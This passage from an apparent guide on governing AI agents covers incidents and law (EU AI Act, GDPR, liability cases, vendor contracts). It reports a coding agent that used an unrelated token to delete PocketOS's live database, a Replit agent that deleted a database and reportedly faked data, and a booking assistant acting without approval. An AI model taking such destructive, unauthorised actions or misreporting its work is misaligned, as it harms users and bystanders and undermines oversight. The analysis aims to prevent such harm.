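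Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The main missing control was a separation between development and live databases. Replit then introduced this separation, along with better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The case also shows that staff should check the backups themselves before accepting an agent's claim that data is gone.

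On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of people who had arrived to collect a car. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes Crane complaining that Railway's system hadn't asked for confirmation.

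Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side, which agrees on the main facts. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway offered narrower ones. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. The deletion also made the customer's backups appear to be gone. Railway restored the data and says the customer has all of it back. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

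Three controls could have prevented or reduced the damage: a token limited to the test environment, no stored keys that the agent could access, and the same delay for every way of performing the action. A company that classes an action as reversible should therefore check that it can be reversed whichever way it is performed.

In the Australian gym-booking case, the agent harmed someone who had nothing to do with it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays an ABC News report of 10 August that an AI assistant changed a booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The notice relies on the news report and includes no statement from the gym, so it is uncertain which control was missing. Presumably, the booking system should not have let one customer's assistant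 alter another customer's place. The agent's user had no authority to restore that place, and it is unclear from the notice whether the gym restored it.

The evidence for other cases is weaker. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security news site, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. The report appears to rest on one developer's account. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes what would be a larger loss, but a company shouldn't base its controls on it without confirmation from those involved.

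Vendors can also remove dangerous commands from their tools. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announced that version 8 of the database tool Prisma would have no command to reset a database. This change protects even users who set permissions badly, though an agent with full rights can still delete the data through another tool.

### What incident reports leave out

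Reports often appear before anyone knows the outcome, and corrections don't always follow. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss", but Railway says it restored everything. The monitor labels both summaries as AI-generated. Counting permanent losses from these entries would probably give too high a number.

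Railway's account doesn't cover what the rental companies lost while their bookings were missing, and restoring the database doesn't compensate any customer who was turned away. *Always-On Agents* recommends that tests measure how often recovery succeeds, how much data it loses and what it costs. Incident reports would be more useful if they included the same figures, along with the agent's permissions and how long it took someone to notice the problem.

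Cyera, which sells data security products, also lists 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Even a complete list couldn't show how often agents cause damage, because it would leave out the tasks they completed safely. Public reports also overrepresent dramatic failures. An owner notices a missing database within minutes, but a company may never discover that an agent paid for 20 boxes that didn't arrive, and it has little reason to publish the mistake if it does.

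### Reversibility before efficiency

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise putting reversibility first, which takes few resources for most of the invoice company's writes. Keeping a 10-kilobyte copy of the old version for each of its 6,000 daily writes would take 60 megabytes a day, or 15 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days. Software checks also add little delay. In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, a crude lock that made agents wait for one another added about a tenth of a second.

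Waiting for people or for a fixed release time costs more. If holding payments until the end of the day made 20 invoices of $4,000 each miss a 2% early-payment discount, the company would lose $1,600 a day. Staff could avoid most of that loss by releasing those invoices before the rest. The hold would let a clerk remove the 50 duplicates from the faulty update before they were paid, which would take two and a half hours at three minutes each. Without the hold, the company would have to ask suppliers for 50 refunds.

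Another drawback of delayed deletion is that personal data the company should erase stays in storage longer. Railway's 48-hour delay seems reasonable when the alternative was a 30-hour outage, but a company shouldn't extend the delay to months just because storage is cheap.

Despite this advice, staff must be able to block a stolen login or stop a runaway agent at once, even if this leaves work half finished. Delaying writes also does not help once an agent has disclosed a supplier's prices. The invoice company could sensibly let ledger entries through immediately, hold payments until the daily release and delay deletions by two days.

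## Legal duties and responsibility

An AI agent can't owe money or pay a fine, so legal duties for its actions fall on the companies and people involved. Reversing a bad payment leaves open who bears the loss if the supplier has already spent the money, and what a regulator can demand if the agent's mistake harmed someone.

### Law, guidance and contract

Much of the advice in earlier sections is voluntary, including the Singapore framework, the Five Eyes guide and ISO/IEC 42001, but it can still matter in court. In *Agentic AI*, the Australian law firm Mallesons expects courts in negligence cases to consider which safeguards and how much human oversight an organisation had in place. A voluntary standard also becomes binding between two companies if their contract requires them to follow it.

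| Source of duties | Company that builds its own agents | Company that buys agents |
|---|---|---|
| General law, such as contract, negligence and data protection | Applies in full | Applies in full |
| EU AI Act | Duties of a provider and of a deployer | Duties of a deployer, unless it changes the agent or its purpose |
| Supply contracts | Terms with the model maker | Terms with the agent vendor |
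| Voluntary guidance | Optional | Optional |

The EU AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that builds agents only for its own staff can therefore be both provider and deployer.

### The new EU dates

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products, such as safety components, they now start on 2 August 2028. Much compliance advice still gives the 2026 date.

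Systems already on the market before the cut-off get a grace period, which ends when the provider makes a significant change to their design. Providers of agents often replace the model, and it is unclear whether a new model with the same tools and instructions counts as a significant change. A company therefore can't rely on staying exempt for long.

Some duties already apply, even to workflows that are not high-risk. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among the people who operate their systems, although under the 2026 law they needn't guarantee a particular level of literacy. Providers of AI that deals directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The invoice company would have this duty if it built an agent to email suppliers' staff.

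### Is the workflow high-risk?

For office work, an AI system's high-risk classification depends on whether its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply it. The guidelines won't be binding. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, expects the final version by the end of the year.

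The invoice workflow is not high-risk, however much money it moves, because paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights rather than company funds. But the company could bring the workflow under the high-risk rules by adding a function that is on the list.

Credit scoring is one possibility, since Annex III covers it when it concerns natural persons. The European Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, but one of its examples treats a system as outside this category if it scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. That distinction will be hard to apply to a trader who uses one bank account for both business and personal transactions.

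The company is more likely to fall under the high-risk rules because of how it manages its own clerks. Annex III covers AI that monitors or evaluates workers, or that allocates tasks according to individual behaviour. If the orchestrator sends difficult invoices to the clerks who caught the most planted errors, it is allocating work by a performance rating, which the Commission treats as high-risk. Sending the invoices to whichever clerk is free would not count. A control meant to make review safer could therefore create new legal duties for the company.

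A recruitment workflow is a much clearer case. Suppose, as an illustration, that a company receives 500 applications for a job and uses four agents to process them:

| Agent's task | Judged by itself | Judged as part of the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Put CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | High-risk, because the ranking depends on it |
| Confirm a professional licence in an official register | Exempt | High-risk if the result affects the ranking |
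| Rank the applicants | High-risk | High-risk |
| Schedule interviews | Exempt | Possibly exempt, if it is genuinely separate |

The exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improvements to work a person has finished, and checks for patterns in past decisions. None applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

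The right-hand column follows from the Commission's view that several AI systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This view explicitly covers agents that work through linked actions. Without this rule, a company could avoid the Act by splitting one ranking system into several harmless-looking agents. The draft is less clear about the limits, because one paragraph keeps the exemption for functions that are genuinely separable, while another could deny it to any system within an interconnected agentic system. Until the final version resolves this, the scheduling agent is safest as a separate product that receives only names and available times.

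Having a recruiter approve every shortlist doesn't change the system's classification. The Commission reasons that human involvement can't alter what the system is for. At most, it can help show that the system's task is only procedural or preparatory.

### What Articles 12, 14 and 26 require

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. A log of only the final rankings in the recruitment workflow would probably not be enough, because it wouldn't show whether the first agent had misread a CV.

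Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a provider can instead have people monitor the system and interrupt it when needed, if that is effective for the system's risks.

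Those two duties fall on the provider. The deployer's duties are in Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page summarises. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, manage the input data, and assign competent people to oversee the system. It must report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities. It must also tell workers and their representatives about a high-risk system at their workplace, and inform people when the system helps to make decisions about them. The recruiting company would therefore have to inform all 500 applicants.

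The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (wording as reproduced by activeMind.legal). If the agents run on a vendor's servers, the vendor may hold most of the logs. The deployer's contract should give it access to them for more than six months if applicants have longer than that to bring a discrimination claim.

A company cannot prove compliance with written policies alone. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies often present an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A company that has followed the steps in earlier sections should already have most of this in the register and the trace.

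### When a buyer becomes a provider

A company that buys a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also takes on those duties if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk, for example by telling a general office assistant to rank job applicants.

Who counts as the provider depends partly on how the vendor described the assistant. If the vendor presented it as suitable for almost anything, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, so the vendor would already have the provider's duties. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service wouldn't help a vendor that advertises the assistant for recruitment. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks vendors may find it hard to exclude high-risk uses under this approach, because many vendors of general-purpose AI mention recruitment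 in their marketing.

If the vendor excluded recruitment clearly and consistently in all its material, the company becomes the provider. The 2026 law normally requires the original provider to help the new one by supplying documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. But the vendor has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company would then have to show that a system it didn't build meets the Act's requirements, without the information it needs to do so. It should therefore check the list of excluded uses before it buys a general assistant.

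### Decisions made without meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to get human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The GDPR's rules on purpose limitation and data minimisation also apply.

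In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether companies could avoid the restriction on automated decisions by splitting the work between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman who had applied for a loan, and the bank turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

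The same reasoning can apply to a chain of agents with a person at the end. If a recruiter nearly always follows the agents' ranking of candidates, the ranking may legally count as the decision. Under guidance endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

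In the illustrative recruitment workflow, the agents shortlist 20 of the 500 applicants, and a recruiter reads those 20 files and approves the list. Nobody has considered the 480 people whom the agents rejected, although the recruiter's approval makes the process look like human review. At three minutes each, reading their files would take 24 hours. The company could instead have the agents sort applications without rejecting anyone, or reject applicants who fail a simple requirement that a recruiter has set, such as having a valid licence. A rejection under a fixed rule may still be automated, but the company can explain and correct it more easily.

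Most decisions in the invoice workflow fall outside Article 22 because they concern companies. A short delay in paying a sole trader probably isn't significant enough to fall under it. Blocking the trader as a suspected fraudster could be, so a clerk with access to the evidence should make that decision.

People can also ask how an automated decision was made. In a 2025 case concerning Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain, in understandable terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over an algorithm isn't enough. An agent's own account of its reasoning isn't reliable enough to serve as that explanation.

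The United Kingdom has loosened its version of these rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows significant automated decisions in more circumstances if the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information, which often appears in CVs. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so a cursory approval is unlikely to count as human involvement in the UK too.

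Mallesons reports that a transparency duty for automated decisions will start in Australia in December 2026. It will apply when an organisation uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

### Is an agent's act the company's act?

In law, an agent is a person or company. Its principal is generally not liable if the agent exceeds both the authority it was given and the authority it appeared to have. An employer can also avoid liability when an employee does something unconnected with the job. Mallesons argues that neither defence fits AI agents, because they are IT systems and not legal persons. It advises organisations to assume they will be liable for what their AI agents do, although it knows of no Australian case on the subject.

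The best-known decision is Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

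The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected that argument. It treated the chatbot as part of the website, for which the airline was responsible, and found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The case is a weak precedent because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. It also concerned a false statement that a customer had relied on. An agent that overwrites a supplier's record makes no statement to the supplier, so the supplier would need a different legal ground for its claim. The tribunal's refusal to treat the software as a separate party does carry over to such an agent.

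The legal basis for a claim depends on the agent's mistake. If the payment agent marks Harlow Paper's invoice as paid but sends no money, the company has broken its contract to pay, and Harlow needn't prove that anyone was careless. If an agent reveals Harlow's prices to a rival, the claim would be for breach of confidence. Someone who has no contract with the agent's user, such as the customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list, would have a harder case to make.

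Courts have also ruled on software that makes binding transactions. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a fault on a Singapore trading platform caused trades at about 250 times the market rate. The platform's operator, Quoine, reversed the trades the next day, which the Court of Appeal held was a breach of contract. Quoine argued that its customer had taken advantage of an obvious mistake. The majority assessed this argument by what the customer's programmer knew when he wrote the trading program, because the program could only follow his rules.

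That test is hard to apply to a language model that chooses its steps at runtime, because no programmer decided how it would respond to a particular price. The case also shows that being able to reverse a transaction in software doesn't give a company the right to do so. A company should therefore set out in its contracts when it may cancel an agent's mistaken orders.

### What vendors disclose and exclude

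A company that is responsible for an agent's actions needs to know how well the vendor tested it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers had published about 30 prominent agents. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. Some vendors may have run tests without publishing the results, so a buyer should ask for them before signing.

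Contracts with AI suppliers usually leave most of the risk with the customer. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms made the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suited its purpose and whether a person should review them. They capped liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and excluded liability for lost profits and lost data.

Suppose the invoice company pays $5,000 a month under such terms, so the vendor's liability is limited to $60,000. If a faulty model update makes the payment agent send duplicate payments of $4,000 each, at 250 an hour, the duplicates exceed that limit in under four minutes. The company would have to recover the rest from its suppliers or an insurer. Holding payments until the daily release therefore protects the company better than any claim against the vendor.

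A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit. A smaller one may have more success asking for notice of model changes, access to logs and help with investigations, because these cost the vendor less. The company should also check that it doesn't promise its own customers more than its vendor has promised it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person harmed by defective software can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the invoice company couldn't use it to recover a bad payment.

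### Stricter rules for financial firms

Financial firms face further duties. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, warned in its 2026 regulatory oversight report that agents may act without human approval, go beyond the authority a user intended, and take steps that are hard to trace afterwards. It suggested that firms monitor agents' access to systems, decide where a person must be involved, track agents' actions and restrict what they can do.

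These suggestions closely resemble the voluntary guidance and create no new rules. But FINRA already requires brokers to have written procedures for supervising their business and to keep specified records, whatever technology they use. If a broker's agent moves a customer's money wrongly, FINRA can discipline the firm for poor supervision even if the customer gets the money back. Ordinary companies have no comparable regulator supervising how they pay for supplies such as paper.

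Stricter sector rules can also replace general ones. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a financial institution meets its duty to monitor a high-risk system if it complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law.

### Dividing responsibility

Legal responsibility and practical control don't always sit with the same party. In the invoice workflow, they would typically divide like this:

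| Party | What it controls | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model's behaviour and updates | Its customers, within the contract's limits; regulators |
| Agent vendor | Connectors, built-in checks, available logs | The deployer, within the contract's limits; regulators, if it is a provider |
| Deployer | The use case, permissions, rules and staffing | Suppliers, people affected, regulators |
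| Business owner | Scope, thresholds, reviewers' workload | The deployer, as employer |
| User or reviewing clerk | Instructions and individual approvals | The deployer, as employer |

The deployer is the obvious party for outsiders to pursue, because they deal with it directly and may not know which vendor it uses. The deployer can then try to recover its loss from whoever caused it. In the Harlow overpayment, the trace showed a poor handoff form and a rule that ignored deliveries. If the company designed both, it has no claim against anyone else for those faults. If the agents had worked correctly until the vendor changed the model without notice, the company might have a claim, but only if its records include the model version and the contract requires notice.

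The owner and the clerk rarely owe anything to the supplier, but they can lose their jobs. If the company disciplines a clerk for a bad approval, a court or regulator may ask about the workload the company had set.

The division of responsibility is much less clear when the other company also uses an agent. Reid and colleagues found that no existing actor is responsible for some risks in these settings, because no single organisation can control the whole exchange. If Harlow's agent and the company's agent agree on a delivery date that neither company intended, each company's log may show that its own agent followed the rules. The companies can settle in advance, by contract, whether such an agreement binds them. Otherwise, a court would have to apply rules about human intentions to two software agents.
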